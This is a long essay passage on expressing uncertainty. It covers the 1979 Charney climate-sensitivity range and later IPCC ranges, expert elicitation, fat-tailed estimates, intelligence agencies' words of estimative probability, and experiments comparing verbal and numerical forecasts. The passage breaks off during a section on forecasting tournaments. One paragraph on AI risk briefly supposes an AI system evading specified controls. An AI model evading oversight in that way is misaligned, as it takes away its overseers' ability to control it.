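The White House science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences how far to trust climate projections, and a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days in July 1979. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues) starts from the extra heat trapped by doubling carbon dioxide, about 4 watts per square metre. The Earth warms until it radiates that heat away. If only the temperature changed, each degree of warming would shed about 4 watts, so the planet would warm by 1°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat. This halves the heat shed per degree and doubles the warming to 2°C. Melting snow and ice uncover darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight, which raises the estimate to 2.4°C. The panel put the heat shed at 1.7 watts per degree, give or take 0.8, which implies a warming of 1.6 to 4.5°C.

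The panel relied mainly on three-dimensional computer models of the atmosphere. Syukuro Manabe's group in Princeton supplied three simulations, which gave 2 to 3°C, and James Hansen's group at NASA supplied two, which gave 3.5 and 3.9°C. Only one of the five had been published.

Hansen's models probably carried too much moisture and cloud to high altitudes and spread snow and ice too far from the poles, both of which would exaggerate the warming. Manabe's models seemed to err the other way. The panel therefore took 2°C from Manabe's models as a lower bound and 3.5°C from the more realistic of Hansen's simulations as an upper bound, and called these bounds "at best informed guesses". It then lowered the lower bound by only 0.5°C because it had found no sign of a strong effect that would limit the warming, and raised the upper bound by 1°C because high clouds were harder to judge. This gave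 a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with the most probable value near 3°C.

The panel did not say how likely the true value was to lie in this range. The body of the report says only that the warming "will be in the range". The summary gives 3°C with a "probable error" of 1.5°C, which in statistics means a 50% chance that the true value is within 1.5°C of the estimate. The panel can hardly have meant this literally, because on a bell curve it would imply a 9% chance that carbon dioxide cools the planet, and the panel had searched for anything that could make the warming even negligible and found nothing. So a reader in 1979 could not tell whether the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C was one in four or remote.

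### A range that stayed put

A second National Academies panel re-examined Charney's conclusions in 1982 and kept the range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, then adopted it.

| Report | Range | Best estimate | Stated probability of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney and colleagues, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | near 3°C | none |
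| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C | none |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C | none |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | none | "likely", in a general sense |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | about 3°C | at least 66% |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | none | at least 66% |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C | at least 66% |

In 1998 Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued that the range had become an "anchoring device". They pointed out that climate science had changed enormously in two decades but the numbers had not, because scientists kept adapting what the numbers meant. In *Boundary Objects*, Lahn recounts that modellers first used sensitivity as a convenient way to compare models, and that assessment reports then used the spread between models as shorthand for how much warming to expect. By 1995, when the IPCC's chairman presented the range at the first UN climate conference, governments could treat it as a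 known fact about the planet, although scientists still treated it as an open question.

The 2001 report illustrates how the meaning shifted. It called the range "likely", a word to which the IPCC had by then attached a definite probability. The next report explained in a footnote that the word had carried only its everyday sense in 2001, and that the relevant chapter had cited no probabilistic studies of sensitivity. A reader who looked up "likely" in the IPCC's table would have found a probability that nobody had estimated, which is a mild form of borrowed authority that required no change to the numbers.

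In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that consensus reports direct attention to the expected outcome, that the numbers for that outcome then become fixed in policymakers' minds, and that policymakers overlook more extreme possibilities.

But a range can also stay the same for thirty years because the evidence isn't good enough to change it. In *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*, Parker and Risbey say that any statement of uncertainty should be faithful, describing how uncertain the experts really think they are, and complete, covering every important source of uncertainty. Their example of false precision is a set of British projections from 2009 that gave exact probabilities for the change in rainfall on London's wettest summer day in the 2080s.

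By that standard the Charney panel did well. It stated a wide range, admitted to guessing and added a margin for what the models might have missed. By contrast, Parker and Risbey describe a later method that gives zero probability to any amount of change that no model in the study predicts. The 1979 range also turned out roughly right, since every later range in the table lies inside it and the best estimate is again 3°C.

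Both readings can be partly true. The numbers were a fair summary of weak evidence in 1979, and scientists may still have kept them later for continuity. The IPCC raised the lower limit in 2007 and put it back in 2013, so the range could still change. Asking the members of a consensus separately is a better way to tell whether it reflects what they think.

### Asking experts one at a time

In 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists about climate sensitivity. They used expert elicitation, a method that obtains a whole probability distribution from each person. Morgan later helped to write *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a guide for the US Climate Change Science Program that explains how such interviews are usually conducted.

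The interviewer visits the expert's office, and they first agree on exactly what quantity they are discussing. The interviewer then asks for the highest and lowest possible values, names a slightly more extreme value, and asks whether the expert can explain how it might come about. If the expert can, the interviewer invites them to widen the limits. The interviewer asks about the middle of the distribution last, because people who start from a best guess tend to set their limits too close to it. The guide reports that warning experts about overconfidence does little to reduce it, but that asking them to explain an extreme value can reduce it considerably.

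All but one of the experts broadly agreed on climate sensitivity. They disagreed much more about a closely related quantity, the temperature difference between the poles and the equator. The consensus range therefore hid both the one expert's dissent and the wider disagreement about the related physics.

The agreement on sensitivity is hard to interpret. CCSP notes that scientists had discussed this quantity more than any other, so the experts may have agreed because they knew more about it. But they had also all seen the same published range for sixteen years, which could have influenced their answers even though separate interviews kept them from persuading one another in the room.

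CCSP advises against averaging experts who disagree, because the dissenter may be right. It suggests working out what each expert's view would imply for the decision and whether the differences matter. It also discourages asking people how uncertain they are about their own probabilities, because there is no "true" probability to be unsure about. But it allows an exception when two experts both say 30% and one knows far more than the other. This is similar to Lohn's reason for asking about ignorance separately.

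A later elicitation showed that an IPCC consensus range was probably too narrow. Morgan and colleagues asked 24 specialists how strongly aerosols, fine particles mostly from pollution, affect the Earth's heat balance. Thirteen put their lower limit clearly below the IPCC's, and seven put their upper limit above the IPCC's, although both sets of limits were meant to enclose 90% of the probability. Pooling evidence may justify a panel's greater certainty, but it would not easily explain why more than half of the specialists thought the true value could lie below the panel's lower limit.

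Millner, Calel and colleagues point out in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists uncertainty* that the standard interview procedure assumes experts' knowledge takes the form of probabilities. Experts will give a distribution when asked for one, even if they had nothing so definite in mind. They sometimes give much wider ranges when the interviewer tells them to include surprises, even if the original question already asked for every possible value.

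The Charney range's success is only one case, so it doesn't show that ranges chosen in this way usually contain the answer. Experts can also be surprised, as they were by ozone loss. In a passage that CCSP quotes, the journalist Dianne Dumanoski recalls scientists debating whether the ozone layer would shrink by 7% or 13% within a century. In 1985 British researchers reported a loss of around half over Antarctica. The comparison is a little unfair, because that loss was local and seasonal, but no one had expected anything like it.

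### The long upper tail

In the Charney panel's simple calculation, an error of 0.8 watts in one direction lowered the estimated warming by 0.8°C, while the same error in the other direction raised it by about 2°C. In 2007 Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker explained why most estimates of sensitivity are similarly skewed towards higher warming.

Suppose that doubling carbon dioxide would by itself warm the Earth by 1.2°C, and that each degree of warming sets off changes, such as extra water vapour, that add a further *f* degrees. Those *f* degrees then add *f*² more, and so on. The total is:

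warming = 1.2 × (1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + …) = 1.2 / (1 − *f*)

With *f* at 0.65, the warming is 3.4°C. If *f* could be 0.13 higher or lower, the warming ranges from 2.5°C to 5.5°C, that is, from 0.9°C below the central estimate to 2.1°C above it. As *f* approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the warming grows without limit.

If the uncertainty about *f* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.13, there is about a 1 in 4,000 chance that sensitivity is below 1.5°C, a 26% chance that it is above 4.5°C, and a 6% chance that it is above 8°C. A symmetrical range such as "3°C, plus or minus 1.5" doesn't show this imbalance. Given these odds, scientists who are equally unsure in both directions about the feedbacks should be much more worried about high warming than reassured by the prospect of low warming.

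Roe and Baker doubted that research on individual feedbacks would do much to shrink the upper tail, but the effect differs between parts of the tail. Halving the uncertainty about *f* halves the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8°C, from 20% to 10%, but cuts the chance of one above 8°C from 6% to 0.1%.

Far out on Roe and Baker's curve, warming of 80 to 160°C is about half as likely as warming of 40 to 80°C, but twice as large, so the two ranges add about the same amount to the expected warming. The same is true of every further doubling, so the expected warming is infinite. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that if the tail is fat enough, and if people would give up almost anything to avoid losing nearly everything, the expected economic loss also has no upper limit. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would then recommend paying almost any price to reduce the risk.

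William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck, also economists, replied that the result comes from assumptions about extreme outcomes. Nordhaus objected to the assumption that the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption nears zero. Pindyck added that the expected loss is finite if this harm has a limit, and that a thin tail can sometimes justify as much spending as a fat one.

The physics is open to the same objection. The infinite sum depends on the shape of the bell curve where *f* is almost exactly 1, and no observation constrains that shape. The curve gives a 0.4% chance that *f* exceeds 1, which would mean runaway warming from any small push, though the Earth has come through many large ones. If *f* cannot exceed 0.9, the warming cannot exceed 12°C. The far tail is therefore falsely precise, because its probabilities come from a curve chosen partly for convenience and nobody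 has evidence for them. However, the critics did not rule out the nearer part of the tail. A sensitivity of 5 or 6°C was quite consistent with the evidence in 2007, and it was worth insuring against even if the sum were finite.

### Do human choices have probabilities?

Future warming depends both on climate sensitivity, which is how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, and on how much people will emit. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of future emissions without saying which were more likely. It wrote in its scenario report that uncertainties due to factors nobody has thought of are in principle impossible to quantify.

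The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that a response to warming has to start from an assessment of how likely it is. Two of the scenarios' creators, Grubler and Nakicenovic, replied two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which was most likely. They argued that emissions depend on human choices, which do not have probabilities in the way physical quantities do.

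Leaving out the probabilities of emission scenarios can change a conclusion without anyone noticing. Suppose the chance of passing a dangerous temperature is 5% in a low-emission future and 65% in a high-emission one. A planner who gives the two futures equal weight gets 35%, but one who gives the high-emission future a weight of one in five gets 17%. The IPCC (2007) reports the argument that if experts do not supply such weights, decision-makers will inevitably supply their own, without experts' techniques for controlling bias. Opponents reply that the models and their input values are themselves in dispute, so experts' probabilities may misrepresent the uncertainty.

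Some evidence supports Schneider's prediction. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (2019) reports that users sometimes assume equal probabilities when scenarios come without any. In the study, experts compared ranges of emissions in pairs and said which was more probable. Their answers varied widely, but despite their uncertainty they did not treat the whole range as equally likely. The results partly support both sides. Equal weights are a poor default, but the experts' answers varied too much to rely on any one expert's weights instead.

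How useful a probability for future emissions is depends on who is using it. An engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall cannot control the world's emissions and has to form some view of them. Governments negotiating those emissions have much less use for a probability of their own decision. They need to know what will follow from each choice, and a forecast that high emissions are likely might even discourage them from making cuts. Estimates of the form "if emissions follow this path, the chance is 17%" serve both, because the engineer can weight each path by its likelihood and the negotiators can compare the paths without weighting them.

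CCSP gives another reason for keeping the two kinds of estimate apart. Scientists think the physical constants of the climate hold steady, so past measurements help predict the future. Probabilities for economies and technologies deserve less confidence because these change, and the twenty-first century will differ from the twentieth in ways that past data don't show.

### What finally narrowed the range

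In a 2020 assessment, Steven Sherwood and colleagues gave a 66% probability that sensitivity is between 2.6 and 3.9°C, a range less than half as wide as the 1979 one. The IPCC drew heavily on the same evidence in its 2021 report, where it chose a range of 2.5 to 4°C and gave a wider range of 2 to 5°C a probability of at least 90%.

Estimates of climate sensitivity improved even though the newest generation of climate models disagreed more than the previous one, with sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6°C. The improvement came from combining three kinds of evidence. Satellite observations and detailed studies of clouds show how individual feedbacks work. The warming since the nineteenth century shows how the planet has responded so far, although aerosols have masked part of it. The distant past shows how it responded to much larger changes. During the last ice age the planet was several degrees colder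 than today, but a sensitivity above 4.5°C would have made it even colder.

A value that is hard to reconcile with one line of evidence becomes much less probable when it is hard to reconcile with all three. Suppose someone starts with a 33% probability (odds of 1 to 2) that sensitivity is above 4.5°C, and each line of evidence is half as probable if sensitivity is above that value as if it is below. If the three lines are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 16, or a probability of 6%. If two of them rest on the same mistaken assumption and count as one, the probability is 11%. Climate scientists therefore have to check what their lines of evidence share, just as the reactor engineers who multiplied the failure rates of two pumps had to check whether one fault could disable both.

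According to RealClimate (2020), a blog by climate scientists, earlier attempts to combine the evidence had struggled to allow credibly for such shared assumptions. Sherwood's group varied its starting probabilities, the weight it gave to each kind of evidence and its allowance for missing information. It also calculated how wrong its assumptions would have to be to change the answer much. The 66% range moved under these tests but stayed between 2.3 and 4.5°C. That wider span is the better one to remember because it reflects some of the uncertainty in the group's judgements, though not the chance of an error nobody thought to test for.

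Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2025), in *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report points to increased willingness*, find that a policymaker who took the IPCC's successive ranges at face value would have become less willing to act after 2021, because the new, narrower range leaves less room for extreme warming. But a policymaker who had doubted the 2013 report, and combined the 2021 report with earlier beliefs, might become more willing.

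In 2025 Hansen, whose model had set Charney's upper bound, challenged the new range. He and his colleagues argued that the true value is about 4.5°C. This is above the IPCC's 66% range but inside its 90% range, so even if he is right, the IPCC's probabilities would not be badly wrong. In the same year Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported that models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce the growth satellites have measured in the heat the Earth is absorbing. That makes the bottom of the range less plausible but is weaker evidence about the top.

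AI risk has no close counterpart to this evidence. Ice ages, modern temperature records and cloud studies can all inform one estimate because the feedbacks they reveal are similar enough to those that will govern future warming. The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on which systems companies build, how they use them and what governments allow, so in this respect it resembles future emissions more than climate sensitivity. The nearest equivalent would be a conditional estimate, such as the chance that a specified kind of system evades a specified set of controls. Researchers could study that with experiments on existing systems, but they would need a reason to believe that more capable systems will behave similarly. Interviewing more AI experts would not provide that reason. If the experts' estimates clustered around a well-known figure, it would also be hard to tell how much of the agreement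 came from the evidence and how much from the figure, as it was with the 16 climate scientists.

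## Words or numbers: intelligence estimates and experiments on readers

IPCC reports define terms like "likely" in a table. The first National Intelligence Estimates, the joint reports of the US intelligence agencies, had no such table, and their writers had not agreed among themselves on what the terms meant.

In March 1951 one of these estimates called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent (not the physicist Kent who criticised the collider reports) sat on the board that had drafted it. He recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days after the estimate appeared, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members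 what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

No attack came, but that is only weak evidence about who was right. Kent's estimate implied a 35% chance of no attack, and the lowest estimate implied 80%, so the outcome favours the lowest by only about 2.3 to 1. The case shows that people can agree on a sentence without agreeing on the risk, and may not notice until someone asks for a number, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

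Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* has better evidence on that. He asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put a percentage on 41 expressions, and counted a consensus when at least 70% of them answered within 10 points of the most common reply. Analysts agreed on "almost certainly" (90%) and "probably" (75%). For "serious possibility", only 49% of analysts were that close, and the answers ranged from about 25% to 95%, so the board had picked an unusually ambiguous phrase. But even for "probably", many answers were spread between 50% and 90%.

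### Kent and the poets

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a table that linked words to odds. They first gave each of eleven phrases its own number, then saw that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them. The second version had only five steps, each with a margin. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points.

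They also kept a word for events whose odds nobody could estimate. An analyst was to call such an event "possible", without adding "serious" or "distinct". So the great advocate of odds in intelligence accepted that some questions have no usable odds, but his superiors often did not. If analysts said they could not estimate how many missiles China would have in 1970, an official might threaten to ask someone who knew far less. Analysts once had to produce tables showing how a foreign country might divide a stockpile of nuclear material it did not yet have among weapons that did not yet exist. The analysts worried that someone would separate the tables from the written warnings, so they printed a caution across the figures in red.

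Kent called his opponents the "poets". One of them accused him of using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". The poets' best argument was that many readers are also poets, who get only a general impression from a carefully chosen word. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. He never got the table printed in the estimates.

### A fair chance

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to assess a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Friedman, Baker and colleagues retell the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, drawing on a 1979 history. The Chiefs agreed among themselves that the exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but they wrote to Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected readers to understand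 "fair" as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable, and the invasion failed.

Nobody can know whether a number would have stopped the invasion. Kennedy might have accepted a 30% chance. Gray was also looking back on a disaster, and blaming a badly chosen word makes the Chiefs look better than saying they let a doubtful plan go ahead. Still, this misunderstanding went in the opposite direction to the one in 1951, when readers took a phrase to mean lower odds than Kent intended. Writers could allow for readers' errors if those errors always went in the same direction, but these two cases suggest that they don't.

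### Too many numbers

In spring 2011 President Obama's advisers gave him widely differing probabilities that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) collects accounts in which the leader of the CIA team put the chance at 95%, the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%, most people said about 80%, and a few went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and decided the odds were about even. In a television interview after the raid, replayed in KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), he called it "a 55-45 situation".

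Bin Laden was there, but this doesn't prove the team leader right, because things with a 40% chance turn out to be true quite often. Likewise, peace in Yugoslavia didn't prove Kent wrong.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama should have received a single number. If 40% of the marbles in one urn are red and 80% in another, a marble drawn from an urn picked at random has a 60% chance of being red. In the same way, they say, a president who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally believable should act as if the chance were 60%. They see no logical difference between deciding with a range and deciding with the single number it implies.

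That follows if the president can say how believable each estimate is. The philosophers who defend ranges against Elga deny that people always can. Averaging also discards the reasons for the disagreement, which mattered here. Friedman and Zeckhauser report in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017) that Obama asked why the figures differed so much. Morell explained that the counterterrorism officers trusted their methods after a run of successes, whereas he had grown wary of circumstantial evidence after working on the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons. If everyone had just said "likely", Obama might not have known that they disagreed.

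If more than half of his advisers said 80%, their average estimate was above 55% even if all the others said 30%, so the even odds he settled on were below the average. But he had grounds for discounting their estimates. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports surveys in which statements that national security officials gave an 80% chance were true only 55% of the time. Those officials were answering quickly, though, while the CIA had been studying the compound for months.

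### The official scale

US agencies have usually defended using words instead of numbers by arguing that numbers make estimates look more exact than they are. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate explained that exact figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". The Defense Intelligence Agency, which had experimented with percentages in 1976, told its analysts in 2015 not to use them to express likelihood. In a leading textbook, Mark Lowenthal doubts that an analyst who says 70% knows any more than one who says 60%, and suggests the first merely feels surer.

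The compromise is a scale of words with published meanings. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, published one in its 2015 directive *Analytic Standards*, also known as ICD 203. The directive requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to choose from seven steps. The table compares these steps with Kent's five and with the most common answers from Wark's analysts.

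| Phrase | Kent's table | Wark's analysts | ODNI's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain(ly) | 87–99% | 90% | 95–99% |
| highly likely, very likely | 87–99% | 90% | 80–95% |
| likely, probable | 63–87% | 70–75% | 55–80% |
| about even | 40–60% | – | 45–55% |
| unlikely | 20–40% | 20% | 20–45% |
| very unlikely | – | – | 5–20% |
| almost certainly not, almost no chance | 2–12% | – | 1–5% |

At Abbottabad, both Morell's 60% and a colleague's 80% would have come out as "likely".

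A scale like this works poorly for catastrophes, because risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 20 share its bottom step and it has no word for anything smaller. NASA's engineers, who put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100, could have called it "remote". The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 is below the scale's range, but a manager who had to choose a word would surely have chosen the same one, and readers would not have seen that the two estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

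Some analysts think seven steps are already too many. A former analyst proposes four in *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, and says that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he wrote or edited used the official scale. His complaint that the scale makes analysts judge probabilities to within five points is wrong, since two of its steps are 25 points wide, but an analyst near a boundary does have to choose between two steps. Forecasting tournaments can test whether coarser forecasts are less accurate.

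Publishing definitions doesn't ensure that readers use them. David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's words on members of the public in 24 countries. People read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Their readings were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the word. Another remedy is to base the definitions on how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) did this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and people understood their scales better than those of the IPCC or of US and British intelligence.

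### Do numbers make readers readier to act?

The second half of the complaint about borrowed authority, the fear that numbers "imply more rigor", is a prediction about readers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested it directly in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. They reasoned that if numbers create an illusion of rigour, readers who see a risky action's chances as percentages should be more willing to support it and less willing to wait for more information.

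In one experiment, 208 students at the US National War College, mostly senior military officers, considered three invented decisions: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Half the students read the chances in words and half in percentages. In one version of the hostage story, for example, the first group read that the hostages were "likely" to be in the compound, and the second read that the chance was 65%. The students then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting, each on a seven-point scale. Another 1,458 people did the same online, and 199 officials at a second military college read just the hostage story.

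If the numbers had any effect, they made readers more cautious. Support for acting fell by 0.45 points online and by 0.81 points at the second college, from 5.33 to 4.52. In the War College group it fell by only 0.10 points overall, which could easily be chance, but by 0.92 points for the hostage version. The second college read that same version, so the effect among officials may be mostly limited to that story. Support for waiting rose, by nearly a point at the second college. Friedman and colleagues also checked whether the numbers had confused people. Readers who saw them felt slightly more confident in their decisions, although that difference could have been chance.

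A less flattering explanation for the caution is that support fell because of the particular numbers used, not because of any general effect of numbers. The researchers converted each word to the middle of its step on an evenly spaced scale, which made an "unlikely" risk of harming civilians 35%. According to an older review they cite, people usually use "unlikely" to mean about 16%. Readers given numbers may therefore have seen more than twice the risk to civilians that readers given words did. Readers of the words did see all seven terms laid out in order, which should have narrowed the gap, but it is hard to know by how much.

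Either way, the experiment is evidence against a simple version of the complaint, that numbers give people false confidence to act. It is weaker evidence about numbers for unprecedented catastrophes. Both versions of the hostage story stressed that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information, a warning that figures in headlines usually lack. None of the probabilities was tiny, and none was a guess presented as the output of a model, as NASA's figure for its boosters was.

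The precision of a number may matter even if the choice between words and numbers does not. In 2014 Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer reported that people take a more precise estimate as a sign that its author is more confident. That would be a reason to round "17%" to "about 20%" when the evidence is poor, but not to replace the number with "unlikely".

People who publish estimates sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with figures such as the number of unemployed people. Giving a numerical range around the figure made people see it as less certain but reduced their trust only slightly. A vaguer verbal warning reduced trust more. Most readers already have some reason to trust official statistics like these, so the result may not apply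 to a contested forecast of disaster.

### Do numbers make estimators worse?

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found more support for the sceptics when they asked people to make the estimates. The War College students and another 1,561 people online estimated how likely each of 35 statements was to be true, including one that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half answered in percentages and half with one of seven phrases.

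The researchers graded the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. If you give a false statement a 70% chance, you score 0.49, and if you give it 90%, you score 0.81. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers converted every answer to the same seven values before scoring it.

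Officials who used numbers scored 14% worse than those who used words, and the gap among online participants was 11%. Converting the phrases to numbers in other ways reduced the gap to between 4% and 8%. The cause was overconfidence. Officials who used percentages gave answers that were, on average, 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who chose words. A person who feels fairly sure may start at 100% and come down to 95%, while someone choosing from a list of phrases would pick "very likely".

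Most of the damage came from the weakest estimators. People who scored better than the median did about equally well with words and numbers. The finding is therefore more a reason to choose estimators carefully, and perhaps to train them first, than a reason to ban numbers.

Using words instead of numbers doesn't prevent overconfidence either. Friedman's 2025 article draws on 63,130 estimates by 1,894 officials from more than forty countries, gathered at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. About two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

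He also tested a remedy for overconfidence by having 689 officials spend about two minutes before the survey reading that earlier groups had been far too sure of themselves. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who didn't read this. That is a real gain for so little effort, but they still did worse than someone who always said 50% would have. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because each official took only one survey.

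In another part of the study, some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100% at most. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110%, so people tend to overestimate whichever possibility the question names. Anyone who asks experts for the chance of a catastrophe, but not for the chance of avoiding it, should expect some of the same bias.

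Surveys like these measure first reactions. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit and found the analysts too cautious. Review by colleagues and the fear of being wrong may correct overconfidence in an office, or even overcorrect it. Friedman's results suggest discounting one person's off-the-cuff number, but that discount may not be warranted for an estimate made under those conditions.

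### A probability and the confidence behind it

In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President Bush about a building at al-Kibar in Syria. By Hayden's account, analysts were virtually sure it was a nuclear reactor meant for weapons. But they could find no other part of a weapons programme, so he could offer that conclusion only "with low confidence". Bush decided not to attack, and Israel destroyed the building later that year.

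Hayden was using "confidence" for something other than probability. It is close to what Keynes called the weight of evidence, and to what Lohn tries to capture with a separate number for ignorance. Friedman and Zeckhauser's 2017 article divides it into three parts:

- **Reliability of the evidence** is how far a judgement rests on facts about the case and not on the assumptions the analyst started with.
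- **Range of reasonable opinion** is how far sensible people could disagree about the right probability.
- **Responsiveness** is how much the estimate would be likely to move if people studied the question further, given the time and money they actually have.

The strength of the evidence, the range of opinion and the effect of further study can vary separately. Climate scientists have detailed evidence and models, but the models still give different answers. On whether the United States and China will go to war by 2030, the evidence is thin and opinions vary widely, but another month of study would hardly change anyone's estimate.

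Responsiveness matters most for timing. Suppose two reports both give a 60% chance that a target is in a building. In the first case, nothing more can be learned, while in the second, a month of surveillance will move the estimate to either 90% or 30%, with equal chances. If a raid is worth the risk only above 50%, a president given only the 60% figure would order it in both cases. In the second case it might be much better to wait, because there is an even chance that the estimate would fall to 30% and the president would call off the raid. At Abbottabad, the CIA had run out of promising ways to learn more by spring 2011, and the danger that the occupants would leave kept growing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that these conditions, rather than a better probability, were what had changed since the previous autumn.

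ODNI's directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't have to work out which part of "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" is the probability. But it still allows analysts to express confidence with a single label. "Low confidence" could mean that the evidence is poor, that experts disagree or that new information is on its way, and only the last of these is a direct reason to wait.

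To test whether decision-makers respond to these differences, Friedman and Zeckhauser gave three scenarios to 223 officials studying at the War College. They varied the probability (by 15 percentage points), whether there was much reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether further study could change the estimate. All four affected how the officials judged the decisions, though the effect of reliable evidence on support for acting narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. On a seven-point scale, support for waiting was 4.31 when the analysts largely agreed and expected to learn little more. It was 5.19 when they agreed but thought further study could change their minds. It was 5.01 when they disagreed and expected to learn little, so officials wanted to wait even though this was unlikely to settle anything.

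In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated each one on the three parts of confidence. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and their ratings differed between questions in consistent ways. For example, they thought their forecasts about gun control laws were especially unlikely to change with further study. People with no training can apparently tell the three parts apart, but the experiment didn't test whether their ratings were correct.

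## What forecasting tournaments show about precise probabilities

Forecasting tournaments test what careful people can do better than Friedman's quick surveys, because entrants can revise their answers as news comes in and later find out how they did. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored a large series of tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Because entrants gave percentages and the questions had definite outcomes, researchers could check whether the extra digits made the forecasts more accurate.

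### Two ways to score a forecast

Friedman and colleagues use the example of a forecaster who gives a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2018. Assad stayed, so the forecast's Brier score (the squared error) is 0.6², or 0.36. If he had fallen, it would have been 0.4², or 0.16. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. The forecast gave Assad a 40% chance of staying, so its score is ln 0.4, or −0.92. If he had fallen, it would have been ln 0.6, or −0.51. A perfect forecast scores zero under both rules.

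Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they really believe. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average Brier score is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part of the result is luck, which nobody can avoid, and the second is the penalty for saying *q* when the true probability is *p*.

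The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most over tiny probabilities. Saying 1% when the truth is one in a million adds 0.0001 to your average Brier penalty, and so does the reverse error. Under the logarithmic rule, the overstatement adds 0.010 and the understatement 0.082, about eight times as much. If you say 0% and the event happens, your logarithmic score is minus infinity.

A proper scoring rule rewards unsure forecasters for reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, infer instead that such forecasters should report the high end of their range. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%. That is much closer to the high figure, but it is also the right probability to act on, for the same reason as in the example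 of the two urns of marbles.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Friedman and colleagues used forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the IARPA tournaments. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins and moved every forecast to the middle of its bin. With three bins, every forecast from 67% to 100% becomes 83%.

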